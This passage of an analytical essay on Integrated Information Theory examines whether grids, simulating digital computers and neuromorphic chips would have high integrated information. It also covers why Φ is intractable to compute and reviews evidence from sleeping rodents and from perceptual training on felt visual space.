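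A high Φ is also hard to interpret. In Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, the philosopher Adam Pautz asks what it could mean for a grid to have ten times a person's "amount" of consciousness. Presumably it wouldn't have ten times as many experiences, or hear sounds ten times as loud. A defender of the theory could treat the ring's high Φ as a sign of dense overlap without ranking the ring above a person, but would still have to say that being the ring feels like something.

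### Can an intuition count against a theory?

Aaronson compares the theory to a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. People would throw the thermometer away, because "heat" means whatever boiling water has more of than ice. He argues that "consciousness" also gets its meaning from clear cases, such as people, who have it, and rocks, which don't, so a theory that gets clear cases wrong must be about something else.

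In *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*, Brette rejects IIT but doesn't think a theory has to be intuitive, since relativity isn't. The comparison helps IIT only to a degree, because physicists could use clocks to test relativity's strange claims about time, while no instrument shows whether a grid of gates feels anything.

Adam McKenty made a better case for distrusting the intuition in a comment on Aaronson's post. People can feel heat in many things, but they know consciousness directly only in their own case. Someone who had only ever felt heat in an electric kettle might reasonably but wrongly conclude that a frying pan could never be hot, because it has no plug.

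Aaronson also accuses Tononi of inconsistency. Tononi counts it in IIT's favour that the theory implies that the cerebellum is unconscious, but he refuses to count the apparent unconsciousness of a grid against it. The two cases differ somewhat, because people who lose most of their cerebellum don't report any loss of consciousness, which supports IIT's claim that the cerebellum lies outside the complex behind their experience. But these reports can't show whether the cerebellum has an experience of its own, so Aaronson is right that they don't confirm what the theory implies about systems that can't report.

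The intuition that a grid of gates has no experience, like the similar intuition about power grids, deserves some weight, but not enough to refute IIT by itself. People judge what is conscious largely by how it behaves, and IIT denies that behaviour is the right test. But a rival theory that explained the human evidence equally well, without implying that a static ring of gates has an experience, would have an advantage.

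### What is known about large uniform grids

According to Mayeux, the exclusion postulate had previously been checked by computation in small examples, but nobody had proved that any system satisfies it. The proof covers a ring, not a two-dimensional grid, and it depends on an unusual kind of unit, the XOR gate. Changing any one input of an XOR gate always changes its output, whereas the units in the models of felt space often give the same output when a neighbour changes.

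Identical units are not a problem in themselves. Unlike the duplicated units in Marshall and colleagues' degenerate network, neighbours in a grid follow the same rule but have different inputs, so they need not always be in the same state. If every unit took the XOR of the whole grid, all the units would always have the same next state, and the grid would have only two possible next states. In the same month as the exchange with Aaronson, Tononi and Koch (2014) reported in *Consciousness* that simulations gave a low Φ for homogeneous connections. This result doesn't contradict Tononi's reply, because repeating a local pattern of connections is different from connecting everything to everything in the same way.

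Small details, such as the number of units, can still create degeneracy. In Mayeux's ring, each state has exactly one possible past if the ring has 20 units. With 21 units, each state the ring can reach has four possible pasts, so each past is 25% likely to be the cause. This lowers the ring's integrated information on the cause side, and the proof doesn't cover such lengths.

Noise can reduce φ_s by a larger fraction in large grids than in small ones. If each unit in a 200-unit version of the ring followed its rule 98% of the time, φ_s under the 2023 formula would be less than 2% of its noiseless value. Noise also affects the smaller sets that compete with the ring, so it is unclear which would have the highest φ_s.

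Uniformity also makes ties likely. Suppose all the units in a uniform ring are in the same state, and the set with the highest φ_s is a patch of ten neighbours. Moving the patch along by one unit gives an overlapping patch with the same φ_s. Under Marshall and colleagues' rule, tied sets that overlap exclude one another, and the search continues without them. In a physical grid, tiny irregularities would break the tie and so determine where an experience had its borders.

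The cortex is not a single flat grid of identical units. The preprint of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* suggests that the main complex in the human brain consists of "pyramids of grids", mostly in posterior cortex. Higher layers could link distant places, making the whole harder to cut. But to be a complex, such a pyramid would need a higher φ_s than any of its layers, patches or single neurons.

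## What Φ-structure would a computer have?

An ordinary computer can simulate a grid of neurons without containing a grid. According to IIT, any experience the computer had would depend on its circuits, whatever program they ran. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised March 2025), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied the theory to a computer small enough to analyse gate by gate. They conclude that a digital computer could simulate a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the person's neurons, without having the person's experience. This conclusion contradicts computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

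### Four gates and the computer that simulates them

*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes how a computer with 117 units simulates a system of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S, called the target. The computer resembles a von Neumann machine, the standard design in which memory holds both the program and the data.

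Four two-state gates have 16 joint states, so a table with 16 rows of four bits (64 bits in all) describes everything the target can do. The computer's program and instruction registers hold this table. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the current state of the simulation. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of many stored values, uses the current state to look up the next state in the table. Buffer units hold the result until the clock lets the data registers change.

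The computer needs eight updates for each step of the target, and the simulated state stays the same in between. Someone who looked at the data registers once every eight updates would see the target's sequence of states, for as long as both kept running.

| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| φ_s of the whole system | Above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for its size | At most 6 ibits in each complex |

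*From cacophony to hierarchy* gives a Φ of 391.25 ibits for a simulated network, which appears to be the value for this target. The Φ values of the computer's 24 complexes would total at most 144, even if IIT permitted adding them.

*Only what exists can cause* (2022) finds some of the computer's complexes in its memory registers and its clock. The clock also suggests why φ_s is zero for the whole computer, since it controls when the registers change but nothing in the simulation needs to send a signal back to it. Adding a wire back to the clock might raise φ_s above zero, but that alone would not make the computer a single complex.

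Taken literally, IIT implies that each of the 24 complexes has an experience. *Only what exists can cause* calls the computer an aggregate of "dust". Tononi and Boly use the same word for small complexes in the brain, which they say would not be conscious in any meaningful way. IIT sets no minimum for what counts as an experience, so their claim is a judgment about how little the Φ-structures of such complexes contain. The experiences would also be very short. Tononi and Koch expected a computer's small complexes to exist on the timescale of its clock. A processor with three billion cycles a second would go through about 90 million of them in 30 milliseconds, the duration that IIT researchers have assumed for a state of the brain.

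### Changing the program

A single comparison could be a coincidence, so Findlay and colleagues also gave the computer a second target. The target's four units, W, X, Y and Z, follow Rule 110, a rule for a row of cells. A cell is ON at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is ON now, unless it and both its neighbours are ON.

The second target's Φ-structure differs substantially from the first's. The computer reproduces the second target's behaviour just as faithfully, but its own Φ-structures remain simple and similar to those it had before. Marshall and colleagues report that the computer also remains fragmented across its different states.

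The computer's structures depend to some extent on the program, because the program is part of the state of the computer's memory. A register that holds ON specifies different causes and effects from one that holds OFF. *Only what exists can cause* therefore describes the structures as "largely indifferent" to what the computer simulates. But rewriting the table does not change how the gates are connected, and the simulated units' connections exist only as entries in that table.

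The same reasoning applies to artificial neural networks that run as software. Running a feedforward network instead of one with feedback does not directly change the connections in the processor. According to IIT, adding or removing feedback in the software would therefore not make the machine more or less conscious.

### Why the simulated neurons don't count

Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. The computer itself is as real as the brain, so they would analyse its transistors rather than the simulated neurons. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues more generally that a simulation is virtual and so has no causal structure of its own.

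The star comparison does not settle the matter, because simulating some things reproduces them. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, and one that simulates a chess player plays chess. Functionalists think consciousness is more like adding than like gravity. IIT's proponents need the explanatory identity to deny this, because a machine without a given causal structure lacks the experience only if the experience is that structure.

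The simulated units seem to have causes and effects by IIT's own standard, which defines physical existence by observation and manipulation. A researcher can manipulate a simulated unit. Switching the register P′ from OFF to ON at the start of a cycle will change the other data registers eight updates later, just as switching P would have changed Q, R and S. IIT's proponents can reply that these effects already belong to the gates. The question is then whether some grouping of the gates has the same causal structure as the target.

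### Grouping gates into larger units

Suppose a researcher considers only the four data registers and checks them once every eight updates. Setting them to each of their 16 states and recording what follows would produce exactly the target's table. IIT's formulas use only this table, so for these units and this time step they would give the target's complex and Φ-structure. The claim that the computer lacks the target's experience therefore depends on a reason for rejecting this choice of units.

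IIT allows a unit to consist of several smaller ones and to update over several of their time steps. Computer designers also think at such scales, treating a register or a processor as one component. But under the method for choosing units that IIT researchers published in 2024, a larger unit must satisfy modified versions of the postulates that a complex must satisfy. It must have irreducible causal power of its own. Marshall and colleagues explain that without this requirement, someone could build an integrated whole out of parts that are not integrated themselves.

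They give two reasons why the computer still doesn't match the target even when its gates form larger units. The units that pass the test do not correspond to what the program does, and bottlenecks in the design rule out a complex with high Φ.

These problems arise from the computer's layout. P′ affects Q′ only through the multiplexer and the buffers. If those gates lie outside the four proposed units, the influence passes through something external, so it isn't part of the four units' power over themselves. If the gates lie inside, each must belong to a single unit, but the multiplexer serves all four registers. The target has no such shared part, because P, Q, R and S affect one another directly. All 117 gates can't form a single unit either, because the whole computer is reducible.

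This answer is coherent, but it depends heavily on the restriction on units. A critic could accept IIT's axioms and formulas, allow any grouping of gates, and conclude that the computer has the target's experience. But without the restriction, researchers with enough freedom to group parts and skip time steps could probably find rich causal tables in many systems that nobody considers conscious. Some rule for choosing units seems necessary, but it is less clear that it has to be this one.

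*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) takes a position between IIT and the usual forms of functionalism. On this view, whether a stored-program computer has the organisation that consciousness requires depends on both its hardware and its virtual level. This view could treat the four registers as candidates for consciousness without accepting every program that produces the right behaviour.

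### From 117 gates to a real processor

A modern processor has billions of transistors, several cores, and many loops that the 117-unit computer lacks. Marshall and colleagues reply that they could in principle extend their design to any size and simulate any target with it. The larger computer would keep the features that break up the small one, so it would also lack a complex with high Φ.

This reply is enough to show that IIT and computational functionalism are incompatible, because that requires only one possible computer that performs the right computations without the right structure. It doesn't show that every commercial processor has only small complexes, since those processors are not enlarged copies of the 117-unit design. A core that constantly exchanges signals with its memory and other cores might contain larger complexes than the published computer does, even if those complexes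 had nothing to do with the program.

Tononi and Boly make the stronger claim that IIT can already prove that present-day computers would not be "phenomenally equivalent" to people, even if they were functionally equivalent. This is plausible if it means only that a processor and a brain have different Φ-structures, since their connections are so different. But they go further in saying that computers may soon do everything people do "without experiencing anything". Supporting that claim would require showing that real processors contain no large complexes.

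An older argument covers all digital hardware but is weaker. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports Tononi and Koch's hypothesis that a digital computer has a very low Φ because each transistor's behaviour depends on only a tiny part of the rest. But each unit in Mayeux's ring has only three inputs, and the whole ring is a complex with an enormous Φ under the 2023 formulas, so units with few inputs can still form a large complex. The bottlenecks that Marshall and colleagues emphasise are a better reason to expect a low Φ, but only particular designs have them.

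The published comparison also predates the 2025 change to φ_s. The target and the computer follow the same sequence indefinitely, which noisy gates could not guarantee. If all the gates are noiseless, then under the new formula neither system contains a complex at the level of gates, as with the coin counters, and the contrast between them disappears. Marshall and colleagues plan to add randomness to the target and to the next computer they analyse.

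The gates in real processors are nearly noiseless, so the same change matters for them. In a hypothetical processor with a billion gates, each of which fails independently once in 10¹⁵ updates, the probability that some gate fails in a given update is about one in a million, and the new limit on φ_s would be about 0.0000014 ibits. This limit does not by itself rule out a complex, because a complex only needs a higher φ_s than the sets it overlaps with. The limit rises with the number of gates, so it could even favour a large loop over the small sets inside it. The list of 24 complexes may therefore not be a good guide to what the current formula implies.

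### Arrays of processors

Some chips consist of many processors arranged in rows and columns, each exchanging data with its neighbours. They look more like the grids that IIT associates with the experience of space, but the layout alone determines very little about their Φ-structure.

In the simplest arrays for multiplying matrices, data enter at two edges and move only right and down. Because signals never travel back, the φ_s of the array as a whole would be zero. Raising it would require feedback in the physical wiring, not just in the program.

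Even with signals in both directions, an array of processors could break up for the same reason as the grid in *Of maps and grids*. Each processor may contain thousands of closely interdependent gates but have only a few wires to the next processor. The weakest cut would then probably run between the processors, leaving the complexes inside them. Treating each processor as a single large unit does not avoid this if the processors have the 117-unit computer's design, because that design is reducible and a reducible system cannot be a unit.

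A grid of very simple cells is a better candidate. In Findlay and colleagues' second target system, the units W, X, Y and Z follow Rule 110 through direct physical connections. Together they have a Φ-structure, which the computer that simulates them does not reproduce. A chip with one small circuit per cell and two-way wires between neighbours would resemble the target system, while a program that calculates the same cells one after another would resemble the computer.

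Under IIT, a particular chip's Φ-structure would also depend on how noisy its gates are and on its current state, since one input to a gate has no effect when another already fixes the output. Engineers know a chip's wiring and the rules of its gates, so in principle they can work out these effects without the guesswork that a brain requires.

### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips borrow features of the nervous system, such as many parts working at once, brief signals like nerve impulses, and connections that adapt locally. IIT does not require neurons to be biological. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, a silicon brain that satisfied the postulates and had a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense as people are.

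In 2025, Marshall and colleagues proposed a test that follows the same plan as the earlier comparison. They would build a model of a neuromorphic computer, make it reproduce the behaviour of a simple target, and unfold both. They mention BrainScaleS, a European neuromorphic platform, as a practical means of running such simulations. They distinguish three possible results:

| Result for the neuromorphic system | What it would imply under IIT |
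|---|---|
| Little or no Φ-structure | The design breaks up much as the von Neumann computer does |
| A rich structure unlike the target's | The system has a rich experience, but not the target's |
| A rich structure like the target's | Reproducing the function on this hardware also reproduces much of the experience |

The middle result would be the strangest, because the system's behaviour would mislead us about what it experienced. For example, a chip could imitate a creature in pain while having a rich experience of a quite different kind.

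Marshall and colleagues expect neuromorphic designs to be more favourable to integration because they lack a central bottleneck. This also makes them harder to analyse, since the bottlenecks in the 117-unit computer allowed computational shortcuts. The machines that are easiest to analyse are therefore the least likely to have rich structures, which is a reason not to treat the 117-unit computer as typical of all hardware.

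Neuromorphic chips can differ in how they work physically. If each artificial neuron has its own circuit and wires to other neurons, the chip's causal structure could resemble that of the network it imitates. But a chip can also use one circuit to update many neurons in turn, keep their states in memory, and send their signals through a common router. Such a chip has the 117-unit computer's problem on a smaller scale, because one neuron influences another through parts that all the neurons share.

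## Can the Φ-structure of a real system be computed?

Marshall and colleagues could analyse a computer of 117 units because its bottlenecks allowed shortcuts. Without such shortcuts, researchers can fully unfold networks of only about a dozen units. Nobody can compute the Φ-structure of a brain, both because the calculation would take far too long and because nobody can measure the table of probabilities it starts from.

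### Searches within searches

IIT requires repeated searches for the option with the highest or lowest score. The preprint of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* defines these searches precisely enough to count the options. The numbers below are for a network of six two-state units.

| What researchers compare | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Scales (how to group parts into units, how long a time step lasts, which states to distinguish) | No fixed number |
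| Candidate systems | 63 |
| Cuts of the largest candidate system | 12,348 |
| Mechanisms, if all six units form the complex | 63 |
| Purviews for each mechanism | 63 for its cause, 63 for its effect |
| Cuts between the largest mechanism and the largest purview | Over 2 million |
| Sets of distinctions that might be related | Up to 9.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Some of these cuts sever the same connections, so software can skip the duplicates. But the searches are nested, which multiplies the amount of computation. The 63 mechanisms have 7,938 candidate purviews between them, and each purview needs its own search for the weakest cut. After finding the strongest complex, researchers search the remaining units for further complexes. All this covers only one of the six-unit network's 64 states.

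The search over scales is the least well defined. According to the preprint, a neuron might count as having two states (silent or firing within a tenth of a second), four states (no spikes, one, two to five, or a burst), or 256 states (one for each spike count from 0 to 255).

Converting a model to two-state units can change the result. In *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements*, Gomez, Mayner and colleagues (2020) applied IIT 3.0 to a model of how the tumour-suppressing protein p53 interacts with its main regulator. In the model, p53 has three levels, and the two other variables have two each. Biologists often convert such models to two-state units, so the researchers also analysed two converted versions. Neither had the same structure as the original. One had only single-unit mechanisms, as the original did, while the other had many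 mechanisms of several units and a higher Φ.

A complex of $n$ units has at most $2^n - 1$ distinctions and $2^{2^n - 1} - 1$ relations, because any non-empty set of units could be a mechanism and any non-empty set of distinctions could be related. (A set of one distinction gives a self-relation.) Three units allow up to 7 distinctions and 127 relations. Six allow 63 and about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, and ten allow 1,023 and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷.

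Actual structures can be much smaller than the maximum possible. The 27 distinctions of the specialised lattice could have formed about 134 million relations, roughly 90 times as many as they did.

### Measuring the probabilities

Even with an infinitely fast computer, researchers would need the table of probabilities. To obtain it, they have to put the system into every possible state and record what happens next, repeating this many times if the system is noisy. A table for $n$ two-state units contains $n \times 2^n$ probabilities, which is 384 for six units.

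A hundred binary units have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible states. An experimenter who could set up a million of these every second would need about three million times the age of the universe to try them all.

Knowing the wiring can greatly reduce the number of probabilities needed. If a unit receives connections from only three others, eight probabilities describe its behaviour completely, so a hundred such units need only 800. Engineers already know these values for the gates on a chip, but they still cannot search every set of gates for complexes. For a cortical neuron with thousands of inputs, it is impossible to measure even that one cell's response to every combination of inputs.

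Researchers have to fill in every row of the table. The standard way of converting the p53 model to two-state units produces 16 states but defines the rows for only 12 of them. Gomez and colleagues point out that the other four rows can be filled in 65,536 deterministic ways, which can imply different causal connections. Recordings of brain activity have the same problem, because they include only the states the brain happened to enter.

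### Totals without a list of relations

Relations are the largest part of the structure, but the preprint shows how to calculate their number and total strength exactly without examining them one by one.

For any set of units $o$, let $k(o)$ be the number of distinctions that include all of those units, in the same states, in their cause and effect taken together. These distinctions form $2^{k(o)} - k(o) - 1$ groups of two or more, and each group is a relation. Adding up the groups for single units counts a relation twice if it shares two units, so the formula subtracts the groups for pairs of units, adds those for triples, and so on:

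$$\text{number of relations} = \sum_{o} (-1)^{|o|-1}\left(2^{k(o)} - k(o) - 1\right)$$

Here is the calculation for the effects a, b, c, ab, bc and abc.

| Units shared | Effects that include them | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | +4 |
| b | 4 | +11 |
| c | 3 | +4 |
| a and b | 2 | −1 |
| b and c | 2 | −1 |
| a and c | 1 | 0 |
| a, b and c | 1 | 0 |

The total is 19 − 2 = 17, which matches the earlier count by hand. The formula is easy to evaluate for a complex of six units, since it has at most 63 terms if the complex's cause and effect states are the same and at most 4,095 if they differ on every unit.

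The shortcut for total strength treats each unit separately. Suppose that $K$ distinctions include a given unit, and that their strengths per unit (φ_d divided by the number of units they cover) are $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_K$ in increasing order. The unit contributes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j\left(2^{K-j} - 1\right)$$

to the total strength of the relations. This works because the weakest distinction determines the strength of every relation it belongs to. If three distinctions share one unit and have per-unit strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 ibits, the weakest belongs to three relations, which contribute 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. That leaves one relation, between the other two, which contributes 0.2. The total is 0.5 ibits.

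Adding up the results for all the units gives the right total without subtracting anything for double counting, because a relation over two units is counted under both but is also twice as strong as it would be over one. Self-relations need a separate calculation, which is easy because each distinction has at most one.

Both shortcuts start from a finished list of distinctions, so they don't speed up the searches for complexes, mechanisms and purviews. They also give only totals, not the form of the structure. For example, the four effects a, b, c and abc form three relations, and so do the four effects ab, bc, cd and de. If every effect has the same strength per unit, the total strength of the relations is also the same. But in the first structure one effect overlaps with three others that don't overlap with each other, while the second is an ordered chain. Telling them apart requires checking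 which effects overlap, and IIT's accounts of space and time depend on that pattern.

### How far the software gets

In *PyPhi*, Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018) put the practical limit of their software at 10 to 12 units. In the worst case, the running time for $n$ units grows in proportion to $n \cdot 53^n$, so each additional unit multiplies it by more than 53.

On 32 processor cores, PyPhi took about a second to analyze a ring of three noisy gates that each follow the majority of their inputs. A ring of five took 16 seconds, and a ring of seven took 2 hours and 45 minutes. If two more gates multiplied the time by the same factor as the last two did, nine gates would take about ten weeks. Times vary greatly between networks because missing connections allow PyPhi to rule out many options in advance.

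The software can also use shortcuts that might give a wrong answer. One tests only cuts that separate a single unit from the rest, which reduced the time for seven gates to about 38 minutes. It can miss the weakest cut, so it may overestimate Φ but never underestimates it.

These figures are for IIT 3.0, in which researchers had to rebuild the whole structure for every cut of every candidate system. IIT 4.0 avoids this work but considers many more cuts. Large networks remain intractable, and even the 13-unit segment detector was too big to unfold completely.

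### Upper bounds

If nobody can calculate Φ for a large network, it might still be possible to say how large Φ could be. Alireza Zaeemzadeh and Giulio Tononi take this approach in *Upper bounds for integrated information* (2024 edition). Adding up the limit for each mechanism, which is its number of possible connections to its purview, gives

$$\sum \varphi_d \le \frac{N^2}{2}\,2^N$$

for $N$ two-state units, or 1,152 ibits for six.

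No network of more than one unit can reach this limit, because mechanisms that share units cannot all have their maximum effect at once. For instance, if every unit copies its own state perfectly, each one has the maximum effect on itself, but no larger group has any effect beyond those of its members. Six such units would therefore have a total of only 6 ibits. In the networks that Zaeemzadeh and Tononi designed to have strong distinctions, the total grew roughly as $2^N$. They suspect that a tighter limit of this kind holds for all networks but have not proved it.

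The limit for relations grows roughly as $2^{2^N}$. For six units, the formula gives about 1.7 × 10²⁰ ibits, which is more than 10¹⁶ times the Φ of the specialised lattice. The limit is therefore no use as an estimate for that network.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi find that the number and strength of relations depend more on the size of the purviews than on the strength of the distinctions, because large purviews overlap more often. For a given total strength of the distinctions, relations are strongest when distinctions that cover the same number of units are equally strong. A uniform grid can produce this regularity, but random wiring rarely does. A network can still have a high Φ without it, as the lattice did with six units that all behaved differently.

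Zaeemzadeh and Tononi hope that Φ will differ so much between brain areas that rough estimates are enough. Upper bounds can show that the cerebellum has a low Φ if it breaks up into small complexes. Showing that posterior cortex has a far higher Φ requires a lower bound and evidence that it forms a single complex. Mayeux proved both for his rings of XOR gates, but nobody has done so for anything like cortex.

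### Do simpler measures track Φ?

Many experiments use proxies, measures that researchers can calculate from recordings and that are meant to rise and fall with Φ. In *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) tested several proxies on small networks for which they could calculate Φ exactly. The networks had three to six noiseless units with random excitatory and inhibitory connections.

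The approximations built into PyPhi were accurate, with correlations above 0.95, but saved little computing time. The researchers compared the proxies that require less computation with the highest Φ that each network reached in any state.

| Proxy | Rank correlation with peak Φ |
|---|---|
| How hard the record of activity is to compress | 0.722 |
| An integration measure based on IIT 2.0, estimated from activity | 0.816 |
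| How many states the network can reach on its own | 0.827 |

These correlations are fairly strong. A low proxy value reliably predicted a low Φ, but a high value did not guarantee a high Φ. This makes sense because a system needs varied activity to have a high Φ, but units that barely interact can also produce varied activity.

The conditions were also unusually favourable because the researchers started each network from every possible state, so the recordings covered everything it could do. Nobody can do this with a brain. The study used Φ as defined in IIT 3.0, which has no explicit relations, so the results may not carry over to IIT 4.0.

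Nilsen and colleagues argue that an experiment with a proxy can test IIT only as far as the proxy tracks Φ. They regard agreement with Φ in small networks as the minimum requirement. Even a proxy that met this requirement would estimate only a quantity, and would not explain why an experience feels the way it does.

### Φ in sleeping mice and rats

Another option is to reduce a piece of brain to a few units and calculate Φ exactly. *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* (Onoda, 2026) did this with existing recordings from the visual cortex of 19 mice and the frontal cortex of 11 rats. In non-REM (NREM) sleep, dreams are less common than in REM sleep and consciousness often fades altogether, so IIT predicts a lower Φ in NREM sleep than in waking or REM sleep.

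Onoda combined the recorded neurons (about 78 per mouse and 42 per session in the rats) into four groups. In the mice, the groups were either four layers of the cortex or random selections, and in the rats they were always random. A group counted as ON if any of its neurons fired within a time window. Four groups have 16 joint states, and Onoda counted how often each state followed each other state to produce a table for waking, NREM and REM sleep. He then used PyPhi to calculate the Φ of IIT 4.0 for every state.

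In the mice, Φ was highest with windows of about 50 milliseconds. At that window length, the layer-based groups had lower Φ in NREM sleep than in waking (p = 0.03). Shuffling the states reduced Φ almost to zero, so the result depended on their order and not only on how often each occurred.

But neurons also fire less in NREM sleep. When Onoda randomly deleted spikes to equalise firing rates, the difference in Φ between NREM sleep and waking in the mice was no longer significant. Φ in REM sleep was still lower than in waking (p = 0.006). This is nearly the reverse of what IIT predicts, since dreams are most vivid in REM sleep.

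The frontal recordings fit the theory better. With windows of 240 to 280 milliseconds and equal firing rates, Φ was clearly lower in NREM than in REM sleep (p = 0.004). The difference between NREM sleep and waking was much weaker (p = 0.049 before correction for multiple comparisons). But with windows shorter than 100 milliseconds, Φ was higher in NREM sleep than in waking or REM sleep.

The choice of window therefore determines whether the frontal data support IIT. Onoda used the longer windows because Φ in REM sleep peaked there. In IIT 4.0, the relevant time step is the one with the highest φ_s, not the highest Φ. If that step were near the 30 milliseconds that Comolatti and colleagues assume, the same recordings would count against the theory.

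Onoda also found that Φ fell sharply during the brief periods in NREM sleep, about 175 milliseconds long on average, when most neurons go silent together. This is less informative than it seems, because each of the 16 states has only one value of Φ in NREM sleep. The fall therefore largely reflects a low value for the state in which all four groups are OFF. IIT also requires separating inactive neurons from temporarily disabled ones, which a single table for all of NREM sleep cannot do.

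A more basic limitation is that the tables come from observation, whereas IIT requires intervention. If an unrecorded area drives two groups one after the other, the first will seem to affect the second even if they are not connected. Mayner and colleagues warned in 2018 that recordings may violate PyPhi's assumptions, including that units do not influence one another within a single time step. Onoda acknowledges that four groups are too few to search for the brain's actual complex, and that the recordings leave out the thalamus, which constantly exchanges signals with the cortex. The study shows that researchers can apply the formulas to real neurons, but it provides only weak and mixed support for the theory.

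### Does this count against the theory?

A theory can be true even if nobody can do its calculations. According to IIT, a Φ-structure exists whether or not anyone computes it, and the brain does not have to calculate anything to have one. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi compare this to statistical physics and quantum mechanics, where exact solutions are also unavailable for most systems and researchers rely on approximations.

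The comparison defends IIT's coherence, but it makes the evidence for the theory look weak. Physicists could solve the equations of quantum mechanics for the hydrogen atom and check the answer against measurements, which gave them good reason to trust approximations for larger atoms. They could check those approximations too. IIT's exact solutions are for networks of a few gates, and nobody can find out what such a network experiences, if it experiences anything. People can report their experiences, but nobody can calculate the Φ-structure of a human brain.

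Approximating Φ is also harder than approximating most physical quantities, because a small error in the data can cause a large error in Φ. Suppose that 20 distinctions share a unit, and that noise creates a spurious distinction that also includes that unit. The number of relations on the unit roughly doubles, to 2,097,130. If the spurious distinction had a strength of only 0.0001 ibits per unit, the new relations would add about 105 ibits to Φ. Estimated probabilities are never exact, so many groups of neurons could seem to have a tiny irreducible effect when they have none.

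Intractability weakens IIT's claims about the quantity of experience more than its claims about quality. Nobody can rank a bat, a baby and a computer by Φ, and it is hard to see how anyone ever could. Parts of the Φ-structure are easier to compute. The effect of a small mechanism on nearby units depends only on the connections those units receive, so researchers can calculate it without knowing the rest of the network. The same local pattern repeats across a regular grid. This kind of calculation is enough to predict how felt space should change with the strength of local connections, and experimenters can test those predictions without computing Φ.

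## Do experiments support the link between brain wiring and felt space?

If the extendedness of space is a Φ-fold, changing the connections in a grid should change how space feels even if the neurons fire as before. Grasso and colleagues expect a change of structure to change any content of experience "even when activity and behavior are held comparable", and they accept that failing to find this would count against IIT. The same reasoning implies that neurons contribute to felt space when they are silent but not when they are disabled.

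Researchers find out how space looks to people by asking them, and answering is behaviour. If every answer stayed the same after the connections between neurons changed, no experiment could show that the experience had changed. A usable test therefore has to keep the neurons' activity and most behaviour comparable while allowing judgments of space to differ.

### Flashing two dots together

In *Plasticity in the Structure of Visual Space*, Song, Haun and Tononi (2017) tried to strengthen connections in the visual cortex of 30 adults to test whether distances would then look shorter. They relied on Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together. Two small dots flashed at the same moment, one in the upper and one in the lower part of the right visual field, 275 times in two minutes. In cats, similar training strengthens the sideways connections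 within the primary visual cortex (V1).

Before and after the training, participants briefly saw a pair of dots on each side of the visual field and reported which pair was further apart. The pair on the trained side kept a fixed separation, and the researchers varied the other pair until the two looked equal. Each participant did this seven times, with training dots between 3.2 and 5.6 degrees apart. (One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.)

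Trained distances looked shorter after training (p < 10⁻⁶). The effect was largest for dots 4.4 degrees apart, which looked 3.5% closer together on average, or about 0.15 degrees. It fell to 1.1% when the training dots were 1.2 degrees closer together or further apart. Song and colleagues had expected the effect to peak at an intermediate separation, because dots that are too close activate overlapping groups of neurons and dots that are too far apart activate groups with no direct connections. Dots 4.4 degrees apart activate groups about 12 millimetres apart in V1, within reach of its sideways connections.

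The paper's headline figure, a contraction of 7.2%, comes from aligning the participants' data at each person's own best separation. This is reasonable because the size of V1 varies from person to person. But choosing the best of seven noisy measurements also favours those inflated by chance, so the 3.5% figure is safer. The same choice would make the effect seem to fall off on both sides of the best separation even if separation made no difference.

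The training also affected perceived distances between places where no dots had flashed. When the test dots were 0.4 or 0.8 degrees further apart than the training dots, the perceived distance between them shrank by 4.2% and 3.6%, respectively. This would be expected if the changed connections indirectly link locations that are further apart. But these figures also come from each participant's best run, so anything that shifted all the judgments in that run would affect them too.

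Song and colleagues did not measure the connections. They acknowledge that the training may have changed the signals from the eyes to the cortex, people's attention, or feedback from other brain areas. They argue that changes in the incoming signals could not affect untrained distances, and that neither incoming signals nor feedback would produce an optimal separation. These arguments rule out simple versions of the alternative explanations. Flashing the same dots at slightly different times would have been a stronger control, because it should strengthen the connections less. The researchers tried such delays only in pilot work with three people, and they do not report the results.

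Even if the connections got stronger, the experiment did not hold activity constant. Stronger connections would probably make a dot at one place excite neurons at the other place more than before, so a theory on which the brain works out distance from patterns of activity could predict the same contraction. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Visual space perception* page, a group there is now studying the neural mechanisms of felt space with Haun and Tononi, starting from this finding.

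### Distances across the blind spot

INTREPID is an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree on experiments and register their predictions in advance. It compares IIT with two theories that say the brain perceives by constantly predicting its sensory input. According to neurorepresentationalism, experience arises when the brain combines these predictions into a rich, multisensory model of its surroundings. Active inference adds that experience depends on choosing actions, such as eye movements, that reduce uncertainty. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) reviews the three theories' claims and explanations but reports no experiment.

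Grasso and colleagues cite this review for the prediction that damage to visual cortex should warp the space around the resulting blind region, as if the surrounding regions had been sewn together. They say this prediction is being tested. The experiment uses the natural blind spot in healthy people, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no receptors. The matching patch of V1 gets no input from that eye, but it still gets input from the other eye and from neighbouring cortex.

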